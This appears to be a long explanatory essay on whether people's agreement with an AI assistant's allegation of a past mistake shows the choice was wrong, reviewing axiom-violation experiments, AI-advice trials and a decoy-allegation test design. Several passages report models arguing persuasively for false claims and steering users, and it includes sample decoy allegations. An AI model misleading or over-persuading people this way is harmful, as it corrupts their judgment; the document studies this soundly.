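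| Independence: if you pick A over B, still do so when each is mixed equally with C | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: if two gambles share an outcome, changing it in both doesn't change your pick | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All rules | about 85% | about 11% | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(Branch independence is what Savage applied to tickets 12 to 100.)

When people did make their choices consistent, they changed their choices of gambles about four times as often as they dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck count those changes as evidence that the original choices were mistakes. The participants had chosen the rule themselves before they knew they would break it, and nobody had argued with them.

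The 37% of violations that people left alone are harder to interpret. In one dominance question, gamble A offered a 10% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $9 and an 85% chance of $9.75. Gamble B offered a 5% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 90% chance of $9.75. B is better because it raises half of the $1.25 chance to $1.50 and raises the $9 to $9.75. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix, 59 of the people who had picked the dominance rule chose A. When they saw the conflict, 20 switched to B, 11 dropped the rule and 27 left both as they were.

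Those 27 people are unlikely to have had thought-out reasons for preferring A. Some may not have followed the explanation, and some were probably tired. In a second version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they picked more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% of violations alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. So if Ruth sees a conflict in her baseline and leaves it alone, that is only weak evidence that she stands by her choice.

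### What the opposite rules measure

People might pick rules because an experimenter has offered them, or because a rule saves them a decision. To test this, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each real axiom with a "control axiom" that reversed its conclusion. For example, the control for transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. They also included six meaningless rules to make the pairs less obvious.

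Participants picked the control axioms only about 11% of the time, and 65% never picked any, so the motives that would lead someone to accept any rule at all explain little of the 85% for the real axioms. But the controls are deliberately absurd, so they can't detect someone who accepts any rule that sounds reasonable. Ruth might accept "Never buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average" because it sounds prudent, even though it would forbid nearly all insurance. A designer would learn more from plausible rules that Ruth is unlikely to hold, for much the same reason that a check on the assistant needs plausible decoys, which are allegations known to be false.

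In the last step, people who had picked a control axiom and violated it changed their gambles to fit it in 20% of cases, compared with 47% for the real axioms. Nobody has a good reason to make a choice fit an absurd rule, so the 20% roughly measures how often people revise a choice just to be consistent. Some of the revisions to fit the real axioms were presumably made for the same reason. But some participants seem to have cared about the corrections, since 46% were willing to give up $1 for the chance to revise choices under at least one axiom.

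The difference disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence axiom online with 500 people. Three-quarters picked the axiom and a quarter picked its opposite, but the rate at which people changed their gambles to fit a rule they had violated was 31% for both rules. If people correct their choices towards a bad rule as readily as towards a good one, a correction is no evidence that the original choice was a mistake.

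In the same online study, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their gambles to fit the independence axiom about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% versus 17%). People with above-average scores did each about equally often. Less reflective people may defer to a rule once they see it, or they may have found the gambles confusing and been glad of the help.

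### Two challenges from 2026

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and repeated part of the experiment. The original code reproduced the published results exactly. But they objected that the analysis counted every violation separately, which gave more weight to people who broke many rules and to axioms with more questions. When they corrected for this and tested each axiom separately, people revised towards the axiom significantly more often than towards its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

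Bayle and colleagues conclude that people don't see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. This conclusion is too strong for some of those axioms. Participants corrected 79% of their violations of the consistency axiom, but so few had picked its opposite that there were only seven violations of the opposite to compare with. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that this case needs a larger sample. The null result for independence is more convincing because the online study found the same thing.

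They then repeated the procedure for irrelevant alternatives online with 451 Americans, changing some of the gambles so that each conflict involved its own pair of choices. This made it clearer what a revision was meant to fix. The axiom was picked by 78% of people and its opposite by 51%, so at least 29% picked both. Many of them can't have understood the question or weren't paying attention. People who had violated the axiom corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The corresponding figures in the original laboratory study were 71% and 17%.

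People in the replication therefore still favored the axiom over its opposite by about three to one, although they made far fewer corrections. A designer who tries this procedure on ordinary users of an assistant should expect figures closer to the replication's, because those users will mostly be online and in a hurry. Most people will correct nothing, and the designer will need the opposite rules to interpret the corrections that the others make.

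Herweg and colleagues, who found that most clear axiom violations were intentional, raise the other challenge. They describe experiments of this kind as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". They argue that the original design preached in favour of the axioms because absurd alternatives made the axioms look good, the word "rule" made them sound correct, and nothing in the display suggested why anyone might sensibly break one.

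They ran a modified version with 237 people at the University of Bonn, using four of the axioms. They dropped the control axioms and called each real one a "choice assistant". At the end, participants reviewed all their choices under an axiom together, including those that were consistent with it. The new display also let participants see when they might regret a choice. In one pair, the first gamble is slightly better by the dominance rule, but there is a 20% chance that it pays nothing while the other pays €30. Someone who would hate that outcome has a reason to take the other gamble.

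The table compares how many people picked each axiom in the two laboratories. It also gives the share of clear-cut violations in Bonn that were intentional, meaning the person still broke the axiom after reviewing her choices and didn't want to follow it.

| Axiom | Picked it, Ohio | Picked it, Bonn | Intentional, everyone in Bonn | Intentional, only those who had picked the axiom at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
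| Dominance | 90% | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 85% | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 40% | 91% | 63% |

The last two columns differ by about 30 percentage points because they include different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise a choice only if they had picked the axiom it violated. Herweg and colleagues included everyone because, they argued, someone who rejects an axiom, breaks it and stands by her choice is the clearest case of an intentional violation. Including everyone is right if the question is whether the axiom is a good standard for people in general.

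Only the last column is relevant to an allegation about Ruth, because she can break her own rule only if she holds it. In that column, most clear violations of dominance were mistakes, while those of transitivity and consistency were split close to evenly. A violation is therefore more likely to be a mistake when the person picked the rule in advance, but this is far from proof.

### Abstract rules and particular cases

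Nielsen and Rehbeck asked about rules in the abstract so that participants could, in effect, advise themselves. If an experimenter explains a principle only after a participant has violated it, the participant may change their answer out of embarrassment. But people may approve of an abstract rule without picturing what it requires. People who picked an axiom were no better at obeying it than people who didn't. Their violation rates were 30% and 24% respectively in Ohio, 41% and 39% in Bonn, and 18% and 19% in the French replication.

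Other researchers start from particular choices. Herweg and colleagues describe experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, who confronted people with arguments about the specific gambles they had chosen and found that people often kept their choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked people about the same retirement savings decision under different descriptions, then pointed out where their answers differed. They didn't state a rule. On average, people revised their answers towards what the axiom implied.

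Ruth's baseline could use both methods. After she writes that she doesn't insure against losses she can pay from savings, the form could ask whether she would insure a $400 phone, a holiday and an old car. If she would insure the phone, the rule either has an exception or isn't hers, and it is much better to learn this before the assistant accuses her of breaking it. In the data, a rule that people endorse only in the abstract has high approval but many violations, and people don't correct those violations when they see them.

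### Questions that create the answers

Suggestion can affect a baseline before the assistant speaks. The instructions for the Ohio experiment, which Nielsen and Rehbeck reproduce in their appendix, included an example of how mixtures work: if you like black more than grey, you might prefer a mix of the two to grey alone. Participants also read that many people would find this rule desirable. The rule is a special case of the independence axiom, which they were about to judge. This mistake is easy to make, though it probably did little harm here, since participants picked independence no more often than transitivity.

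The lower approval in Bonn may be another example. The missing control axioms could explain it, but the researchers also changed the label and the explanations. In Ohio, the consistency axiom said only that people should answer the same question the same way twice. In Bonn, it was more demanding and covered any two gambles with the same odds and prizes, so some of the fall from 85% to 54% may have causes other than framing.

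For Ruth, a question like "How worried were you about a large bill?" is risky. She might write that she was fairly worried, and her answer would then look like evidence, recorded before the conversation, for the assistant's claim that fear decided the matter. The form should first ask an open question about her reasons, and the assistant shouldn't write the form. To find out how much the questions affect the answers, a designer can randomly give people different versions of the form and compare the baselines. If the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, they partly reflect how the form was written.

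### People with no settled view

Ruth may not have had a firm preference that the assistant could get right or wrong. In Ohio, 46% of the people who wanted to follow the consistency axiom broke it by answering the same question differently within a single session. Nielsen and Rehbeck had chosen questions on which people were likely to be nearly indifferent, such as a choice between an even chance of $3 or $15 and a gamble with a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $12.

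People corrected 79% of these violations and never simply dropped the rule. This may be weaker evidence of mistakes than it looks, because someone who doesn't mind which gamble she gets loses nothing by making her answers match. Nielsen and Rehbeck say their experiment can't identify indifference. One of their online participants said the choices that broke the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and reported switching them all to what the rule would pick.

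Signs that a person's view is unsettled are that they answer a repeated question differently and report confidence near 50%. Their later revisions may also follow whichever description they read last. The form should let Ruth say that she could have gone either way. If she said so and later agrees that she chose wrongly, she is more likely to have formed a new preference than to have discovered an old one.

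### Judging before seeing AI advice

Writing down an answer can also make people defend it. Ruth might reject a true allegation because she has already committed to a reason for her plan. In Bonn, people kept their original answer about an axiom in 90% of cases, though some no doubt still believed it. In Sigmund's thesis, *The Role of Decision Context and Cognitive Reflection in AI Advice Acceptance*, people made financial and travel decisions before they saw an AI's advice, and then largely stuck to them.

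Sticking to an answer protects people from bad advice, but it also keeps them from using good advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje et al. (2026) studied people deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They report that delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also more likely to disregard correct advice. Like a warning, a baseline could make Ruth less likely to agree with true allegations as well as false ones.

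Having Ruth answer first gives the designer something to compare her later answer with. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people predicted whether a company would hire various candidates, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. They earned $0.075 for each correct prediction at both stages. Without payment for the first answer, they could have saved their effort for the second. The researchers set up the task so that the AI was more accurate than people with the same information, but less accurate than people who had information it lacked. Ruth may be like the second group when the question is what she wants.

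To test whether people are defending what they wrote, a designer can randomly vary whether they see their baseline when they respond to an allegation. Ruth may feel bound by her entry if she can see it, but if she can't, she may misremember it, as people misremembered their predictions about Nixon's visits. If agreement is much lower among people who can see their entries, either effect could be the cause. A third group that never fills in a baseline would help to separate the two effects, because those people have no entry to defend.

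The size of a change also matters. A trial registered in 2026, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, gives some participants helpful AI advice on two cases, then gives everyone misleading advice on a third. Its main outcome is how far each person moves from a recorded first answer, towards the AI's recommendation or away from it. Ruth's change could be measured the same way. If she was 70% sure of her plan before the explanation and is 60% sure after it, she still favours the plan, even if she politely told the assistant that it was right.

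## Choosing who explains the alleged mistake and how

Once Ruth has recorded her choice, her reasons and her rules, a designer has to decide how to tell her what the assistant thinks she got wrong. The assistant can explain it, or the designer can give the job to another model, a person or a fixed text. The designer can also show Ruth two of her own conflicting choices without comment. Having something other than the assistant explain the mistake reduces the assistant's influence, but Ruth may also miss something she needed to know.

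| How Ruth hears of the allegation | Influence this removes | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant explains it | None | Nothing the assistant knows |
| The assistant asks questions and gives no verdict | Its stated opinion, though it still picks the questions | Plain facts, such as the odds of a claim |
| A second model explains it | The first assistant's rapport with her, and its interest in being right | Details she told only the first assistant |
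| A person or a fixed text explains it | The fluency of a model; with a fixed text, also replies to her objections | With a fixed text, answers to her questions |
| She sees only the inconsistency | All argument | The reason it matters, and any mistake that isn't an inconsistency |

The order is approximate, because a forceful person can put more pressure on Ruth than a model that asks bland questions. But people seem to be worse than models at arguing for false claims, as Jones and colleagues found with their human advisers.

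Even with the last option, someone or something has to choose which inconsistency Ruth sees. If the assistant chooses, it can show her only the one that makes her home plan look foolish, so a separate program should choose by a fixed rule.

### Arguments for and against Savage's axiom

Decision researchers had this problem with human explainers. In the 1960s, Kenneth MacCrimmon wanted to know whether business executives would accept the axioms of decision theory on reflection. He gave them choices that included a version of Allais's gambles, then showed them two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One answer gave the choices that fit Savage's theory, with a defense of the theory. The other gave the choices Savage had made at lunch, with the appeal of a guaranteed prize as the reason. The executives wrote down which answer they preferred and why.

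After the executives made their initial choices, MacCrimmon discussed the axioms with them for about half an hour. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) recount in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that most of the executives' choices agreed with the axioms either at the start or after this discussion. Mongin (2019) notes that the shift towards the theory came during the interviews, and that MacCrimmon did not report how many of those who shifted made final choices that matched their reasons.

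Later researchers suspected that the interview had pushed people. MacCrimmon meant it partly to check that they had understood, but a participant can hear a clarification as an argument. For example, "Do you see that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same either way?" is a fair test of comprehension, but it also contains Savage's whole argument. Similarly, if someone asks Ruth whether she realises that she pays $300 for protection worth $100, she will probably take the question as a hint that she is making a mistake.

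Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices. In their first experiment, published in 1974, they asked 29 people to choose between Allais's gambles, read an argument against their choice, and choose again. Few changed their minds, and 17 of the 29 ended with the pattern that Savage had called an error.

Their second experiment seemed to contradict the first. New participants read both arguments before making any choices. They rated Allais's argument as more convincing, but most chose as Savage's theory requires. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results. People in the first experiment may have been defending choices they had already made. Whatever the cause, a designer who asks Ruth only whether an explanation is convincing may learn little about which plan she would pick.

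Those who kept their choices may not have understood the axiom. To address this, Eli trained people on three rules and tested whether they understood them, in a 2017 experiment that Benjamin and colleagues describe. One rule was the axiom, one came from Allais's argument, and the third contradicted both. Among people who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would have. But when Herbert Moskowitz had students make such choices with their own course grades at stake, they moved slightly towards Savage's theory after reading an argument on each side.

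Slovic and Tversky's first experiment is weak evidence because it had only 29 participants and their choices were imaginary, so economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated it with 147 people and real money. As in the original, everyone made a choice, read an argument against it, and then chose again.

| First choices | Argument they read | Consistent with Savage's principle afterwards | Inconsistent with it afterwards |
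|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the principle (87 people) | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| Inconsistent with the principle (60 people) | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

After reading the arguments, 65 people (44%) switched sides, but the number who broke the principle only went from 60 to 61 because the switches in each direction nearly cancelled out. If the economists had used only Savage's argument, they could have reported that 53% of the people who made a mistake corrected it once someone explained it. But 38% of the people who had followed the principle broke it after reading the opposite argument. These percentages probably overstate the arguments' effect, because some people would have changed their answers just from answering twice, and the experiment had no group that chose again without reading anything.

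The arguments also changed which inconsistencies people had. At first, people broke the principle in both directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 broke it in the direction that Allais had defended, and 11 in the other, which nobody had defended. People seem to give up an inconsistency that they can't justify and keep one that they can. This is a problem if only the assistant gives reasons, because Ruth may abandon a choice that she would have kept if someone had argued for it.

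That is the reason to give her both sides, but doing so may not make her much less likely to switch her choice. In another Osnabrück experiment, some people saw both arguments and others saw only the argument against their own choice. The experiment found no difference in how often the two groups switched.

### A group that gets no explanation

An experiment can measure the effect of an explanation only if some participants reconsider their choices without one. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez included such a group in a preregistered experiment in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*. They had 450 people play ten versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by being selfish whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither is selfish than if both are.

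People first decided whether to let a rule choose for them, then made their own moves and could revise their decisions where the two conflicted, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure. One rule always picked the selfish option, and a cooperative rule picked the option that makes the better joint outcome possible. One group got an explanation of each conflict. A second group followed the same steps but never saw the cooperative rule. A third group reconsidered without any explanation of the conflicts.

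Comparing the first and third groups isolates the effect of explaining, and comparing the first and second isolates the effect of leaving out the alternative. Ruth would be in the second group's position if she heard only about average cost. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez ran a further experiment, also with 450 people, about contributions to a shared pot. They conclude that most departures from the selfish strategy are preferences rather than mistakes. That conclusion may be easier to support in games, since everyone can think of a reason to cooperate.

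### Showing people their own conflicting answers

Benjamin and colleagues tried to do without arguments. They asked 596 Cornell students to make 36 imaginary choices about investing for retirement, and described what was really the same choice in several ways. For example, one screen showed an investment as two even chances in a row, and another showed the same investment with the final odds already worked out. Then the students met their own inconsistencies:

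1. A program found pairs of screens on which the student had made the "same" choice differently, and put both on one screen.
2. It asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices.
3. If the student said no, it asked which choice she preferred. She could also change her mind and keep both, or swap both.
4. It showed her what her new choices would look like, asked her to confirm them, and asked why she had changed.

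Benjamin and colleagues never stated an axiom to the students or told them that an inconsistency was bad. This required breaking the independence axiom into six steps, each simple enough that a student could see for herself why someone might want the two answers to match. The researchers also hid their purpose by mixing in placebos, pairs of answers that already agreed. In the first round, a student saw about ten placebos and ten real inconsistencies.

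The 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later revised 46.0% of their inconsistencies and 1.9% of the placebos. By the end of that session, they had 8.4% of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4% at the start of the study.

The placebo result is reassuring, but it shows only that people don't change every choice they are shown. Because a placebo contains no conflict, it can't show whether people resolve a conflict just because someone has pointed it out. A stricter placebo would be two choices that differ for a good reason, such as insuring a house but not a bicycle. If Ruth "corrects" that too, her other corrections are weaker evidence that she had made mistakes.

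One of the six steps provides some evidence of this kind. It requires people choosing between two investments at age 50 to make the same choice whether or not they turned down a safe investment at 35 to get there. Someone who thinks about what she gave up might well choose differently. Students broke this requirement 13.9% of the time at the beginning and 14.2% at the end, while they broke the other five less and less. If the procedure had simply pushed them to be consistent, it would probably have reduced this inconsistency too.

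When the students revised a choice, they gave "I made a mistake when I first chose" as the reason 45.7% of the time, and 38.4% of the time they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axioms, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people want after thinking. But Ruth's case concerns an allegation about a past choice, and only the first answer supports that. Even without an explanation, and with every precaution against steering, the students attributed a large share of their changes to new preferences.

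The new preferences were not very stable either. Students' initial choices in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time, and their final choices matched only 72.2% of the time. Most of the changes students made to be consistent within a session did not bring their answers closer to those they gave in the other session.

A designer could do even less and just ask Ruth whether she'd like to change anything, which sometimes works. In an experiment by Gaudeul and Crosetto, people had 20 seconds in which they could revise a choice. Their first choices showed a well-known bias, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive, but their final choices did not. Benjamin and colleagues argue, however, that only asking people whether they want to change anything probably misses mistakes they would admit to if they noticed them, while stating an axiom outright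 probably makes it seem more widely accepted than it is. They suggest treating the results of the two methods as lower and upper bounds.

### AI advice and AI questions

A language model can intervene most lightly by asking questions without giving its opinion. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, compared this approach with ordinary advice in a trial with 3,793 adults in Britain and America, reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no AI, and a second could click to consult Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. A third got the model's advice by default. The fourth got a version instructed to withhold answers and encourage reflection with open questions, although it could name common decision traps.

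Each scenario had two versions, and the difference between people's answers to them measured the bias. The figures for reflective prompts, the decoy and the moral dilemma combine estimates from BIT's statistical models.

| Bias | Difference measured | No AI | Advice by default | Prompts to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | More people keep a worse meeting room if they have already paid $300 for it instead of $30 | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
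| Outcome bias | More taxi drivers abandon the more reliable route if it made them late last time | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring | The median guess of daily US births rises if people first see the number 50,000 instead of 100 | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy | Fewer people pick a cheap subscription if the list includes a pointless expensive one | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |
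| None (a moral dilemma) | More people approve of diverting a train to save five lives than of pushing a man in front of it | 71 points | 67 points | 56 points |

Advice made a statistically clear difference in the first four rows, and prompts to reflect did so only in the last. Advice helped a great deal with three biases. The outcome bias result is encouraging for Ruth, because the taxi driver's bad trip is like her three years without a claim. In both cases, one stretch of luck is weak evidence of whether the decision was good.

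An explainer can name a bias accurately and still pass it on. According to BIT, the model could correctly identify the pointless subscription as a decoy that pushes people towards the expensive bundle, then recommend the bundle as the logical choice because it compared so well with the decoy. Without the decoy, the model could warn people that the bundle's price was a manipulative trick and recommend the cheap option. Someone who read the advice to buy the bundle would have had good reason to think the model had protected her from the decoy.

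The reflective prompts had little effect on the four biases. That is good if the only aim is to avoid steering people, but it also means people kept making errors that a plain statement of the facts might have prevented. The results for the moral dilemma suggest that questions steer people too. BIT thinks the prompts may have made people notice how similar the two scenarios were. But similarity isn't a reason to treat them alike, since many philosophers think pushing a man to his death is morally different from diverting a train. Likewise, if an assistant asks Ruth what her home and car insurance have in common, the question already suggests that she should treat them alike.

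Uneven dropout makes these results less certain. In the group without AI, 94% of people finished the survey, compared with 70% of those given advice by default and 65% of those given reflective prompts, because waiting for the model took time. Those who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that under worst-case assumptions some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

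At the end, everyone answered new questions about sunk costs and decoys without AI, and the groups no longer differed. People had apparently accepted the model's answer without learning a principle from it. If Ruth agreed because the assistant had helped her recognise a standard of her own, she would presumably apply it to her phone insurance too.

### A second model

A designer might have a different company's model explain the allegation. That model hasn't spent ten minutes complimenting Ruth, and nobody rewards it when she agrees with the first model. Before it sees the allegation, it should look at her choice and her baseline and say whether it finds a mistake. Otherwise it may just write a better defence of the allegation.

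But a different company's model may not give an independent judgment. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* found that the classic human biases persisted from one generation of models to the next. If two models have learned to treat insurance as a bad deal whenever it costs more than it pays out on average, both will call Ruth's plan a mistake.

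Suppose again that the first assistant makes 100 allegations, of which 40 are true. A second model supports 36 of the true ones. How strongly its support indicates that an allegation is true depends on how many of the 60 false ones it also supports.

| | Mostly separate errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| True allegations it supports, out of 40 | 36 | 36 |
| False allegations it supports, out of 60 | 12 | 36 |
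| Likelihood ratio of its support | 90/20 = 4.5 | 90/60 = 1.5 |
| Probability that an allegation it supports is true | 75% | 50% |

A designer can't use the second model's general accuracy to work out which column applies. A model could judge 95% of ordinary choices correctly and still repeat most of the first assistant's errors, if both misjudge the same unusual people. The designer has to take cases the first assistant is known to have got wrong and count how often the second model makes the same mistake. Adding a third or fourth model that makes those mistakes too would help very little, although Ruth would find a unanimous panel impressive.

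Agreement between models also doesn't show how Ruth will respond. Even if the second model judges well, it may be as persuasive when wrong as the models Jones and colleagues studied. It is probably more useful for screening allegations before Ruth hears them than for explaining them to her.

### Two models on opposite sides

Another possibility is to have one model argue that Ruth made a mistake and another argue that she didn't. This removes the one-sidedness and gives her a defence of her plan that she might not have thought of herself. But she may side with whichever model is more persuasive, and flattery or a well-chosen example could be enough to sway her.

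A designer can measure how much people's agreement depends on which model argues each side by randomly swapping the models' sides. Suppose 70% of people agree that they made a mistake when model A argues that they did and model B argues that they didn't, but only 40% agree when the models swap sides. The choices being judged are the same in both groups, so the difference of 30 percentage points comes from which model argued each side. Using two copies of the same model would remove most of that difference.

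It would not make the two sides equally easy to argue. The case against Ruth's plan is a short sum that any model can do, but the case for it depends on how she would cope with a $1,500 bill, which she knows better than either model does. A defence that leaves this out will sound vague beside the arithmetic, even if it is the stronger case. So both models should be given her baseline, where she wrote that she had $900 in savings.

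A debate is also the wrong format when someone can check the alleged mistake against a record. If Ruth ticked the wrong box, she needs to see the form. A model that argues well that she ticked the right one will only make a plain fact seem doubtful.

### Three ways to tell Ruth

The assistant's own explanation is a verdict:

> Your low deductible was a mistake. You wanted to keep your costs down, but the thought of a big bill scared you, so you are paying $300 a year for protection worth $100.

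This tells her something useful about the price, but it also tells her what she wanted, how she felt and what to conclude.

A balanced pair keeps the facts and drops the conclusion. A designer would write it in advance and show the two halves in random order:

> One reason to take the high deductible is that you would save $200 a year on average. It costs $300 a year less, but about one year in ten you would have a large claim and pay $1,000 more. One reason to take the low deductible is that you would pay $500 instead of $1,500 when you had a large claim, and you wrote that you had $900 in savings. It costs $300 a year more, and you would have a large claim about one year in ten. Which of these reasons mattered more to you when you bought the plan? You can also answer "neither", "something else" or "I could have gone either way".

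Both halves give the price per year, because stating one of them as $25 a month would bias the comparison. The question is about what mattered to her when she bought the plan. A separate question should cover which plan she would pick now, so that a change in her preferences isn't counted as a mistake. The "something else" option also matters, because people may have reasons that a pair of answers about costs and savings doesn't cover. Benjamin and colleagues mention a study in which interviewers helped Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, find the cheapest plan for their prescriptions, but few wanted to switch. Some had a plan that a relative had chosen, and others feared that a new one would turn out worse in some way they couldn't foresee.

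For the bare inconsistency, suppose Ruth's car insurance offers the same two deductibles for the same difference in price, with about the same chance of a large claim:

> For your home, you chose a $500 deductible over a $1,500 one and pay $300 a year more. For your car, you chose a $1,500 deductible over a $500 one and pay $300 a year less. Would you like to keep both, change the home plan, change the car plan, or change both?

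Nothing here suggests that the home plan is the mistake. If Ruth changes the car plan instead, she resolves the inconsistency in a way that counts against the assistant's allegation. She may also keep both plans, because she could take the bus for a month but couldn't do without a kitchen. This version only works if she has made a second, comparable choice, so it can't be used if she has only ever insured a house.

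A designer who isn't sure which version to use can assign people at random to one or the other. If 55% agree with the allegation after the verdict and 25% after the balanced pair, the wording accounts for the 30-point difference. But the designer can't tell how many of the extra agreements are correct without already knowing that some of the allegations are false.

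## Testing with false allegations

A designer can test how readily people agree with false allegations by having the assistant make some. The designer knows that these *decoy allegations* are false from evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant or on the person's agreement. The assistant argues for the decoys as convincingly as for its real allegations, and the designer compares how often people agree with each. If people agree equally often with both, and the decoys are comparable to the real allegations, their agreement is not evidence that the real allegations are true.

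Suppose Ruth turned down insurance for her $400 phone at $8 a month. Her baseline says that she doesn't insure against losses she can pay from savings, that she has $900 saved, and that she would replace the phone herself. A decoy could read:

> Turning down phone insurance broke your own rule. You pay extra on your home so that a sudden bill can't hurt you, but you left yourself open to a $400 bill to save $8 a month.

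Ruth never held the rule she is accused of breaking, and her choice fits the rule she wrote down. The figures are correct, though, and the argument sounds reasonable.

### Four groups

The designer finds two choices for each person, one that the assistant flagged as a mistake without prompting and one that the records show to be sound. The designer excludes anyone who doesn't have both. Otherwise, the people who heard false allegations might be unusually careful, with more sound choices to pick from, and may be harder to persuade. The designer then randomly assigns the remaining people to one of four groups.

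| Group | Choice in question | What the assistant argues |
|---|---|---|
| Real allegation | Ruth's home plan, which it flagged | She broke her own rule |
| Decoy | Her phone, where the records show she kept her rule | She broke her own rule |
| Defence | Her home plan | She kept her own rule |
| No explanation | Both, in random order | Nothing |

Everyone answers the same question about whether their choice was a mistake by their own standards at the time. Each person hears at most one explanation, because someone who spots a decoy will probably distrust later explanations.

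The defence group shows how much people's answers depend on the side the assistant takes. If most people call the home plan a mistake after hearing the case against it, and most call it sound after hearing the case for it, the assistant could have got either answer. The group with no explanation shows what people think of their choices without hearing either case.

### Choosing and matching decoys

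To know that a person's choice was sound, a designer needs evidence from the time, such as the form the person sent or the rules in their baseline. No such evidence could show that an allegation about a wrong aim is false, so designers can't make decoys for wrong aims. They can measure how readily people agree with false claims about their rules, but they can only guess that people agree as readily with false claims about their aims.

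Decoys should allege the same kinds of mistake as the real allegations, in the same proportions. They should also match them in three other ways:

- **Length.** Both should have about the same number of words and cite about the same number of facts about the person.
- **Confidence.** If the real allegations say "this was a mistake", the decoys can't say "this may have been a mistake".
- **Plausibility.** Strangers who haven't seen the baselines should find both equally believable, and should do no better than chance at guessing which are decoys.

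Strangers need to judge the plausibility of the allegations, because matching them on how believable they seem to the people they are about would remove the difference the designer is trying to measure. For example, Ruth may reject the phone decoy because she remembers deciding that she could afford a new phone. A stranger can't know that, so it shouldn't affect the matching.

An assistant may also write real allegations and decoys differently if it makes the real ones on its own and the decoys on request. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models that had to defend false answers made false statements in nearly every conversation. An honestly mistaken assistant would mostly cite true facts and draw the wrong conclusion. One remedy is to give the assistant the same instruction in both cases, to argue using only true facts that a particular choice was a mistake, without telling it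 which choices it had flagged itself.

### A chatbot's account of people's values

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) uses a similar but not identical design. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a friend, and sent it an average of 159 messages each. Day's instructions didn't mention values. As a baseline, participants also filled in a standard 57-question survey that scores 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and personal security.

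In an interview, participants then read how four "personas" (language models imitating a person) answered five questions. Two questions were about wealth and community. Participants had written the other three as questions they would ask a possible friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" They rated each answer from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing which persona had written it.

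| What the persona was built from | Wealth | Community | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random survey scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

On the personal questions, participants rated the persona built from their chats 2.56 points above its opposite. But the opposites were easy to spot, because the model had been instructed to contradict the participant. Some participants remarked on how wrong the answers were. One said she would never say such things, and another called an answer "a pretty good dream ... for someone else". The random persona is closer to a decoy, because nobody designed it to sound wrong. Against the random persona, the gap was 1.13 points. Participants said they gave it middling scores because it was pleasant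 and general enough to fit almost anyone.

The ratings also don't separate an answer's content from its style. The chat persona had picked up participants' habits of speech, so it could score well by sounding like them. Some people also recognized themselves in contradictory answers. One participant gave both the chat persona and its opposite 6 out of 6 and said the two didn't contradict each other.

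Participants then made three blind comparisons between charts of the 19 values. They chose first between their survey chart and its inverse, then between a chart that a model had inferred from their chats and its inverse, and finally between the survey chart and the model's chart. To make an inverse, the researchers reversed each score around the person's average, so a value two points above it went two points below. Yun and colleagues report a result only for the last comparison, in which 15 of the 20 participants preferred their own survey chart. This is probably not chance, since twenty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. But the preference may partly reflect memory, because the participants had answered the survey themselves.

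The interviewers then revealed which chart was which, and participants could read the model's reasoning for its answer to each survey question. One man had given 5 out of 6 to the statement that his country's security and stability are important to him. The model gave it 2, explaining that he didn't really think about it, though the subject had just never come up in his chats. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He had chosen his own chart over the model's when he couldn't see any reasoning, but now he seemed to give up one of his answers because the model's answer came with a reason.

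He may have been right to agree that he had made a mistake. Someone can tick 5 because a stable country sounds good, then realise that it hardly matters to him. But a person can also value something without mentioning it to a chatbot. Yun and colleagues consider the man's reaction a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated answer too much.

Other participants were not persuaded. The model told one man that wealth wasn't important to him, citing the cheap but good kebab he'd had for lunch. He laughed and called this "super forced". If all the decoys in a trial were this weak, people would look very discerning.

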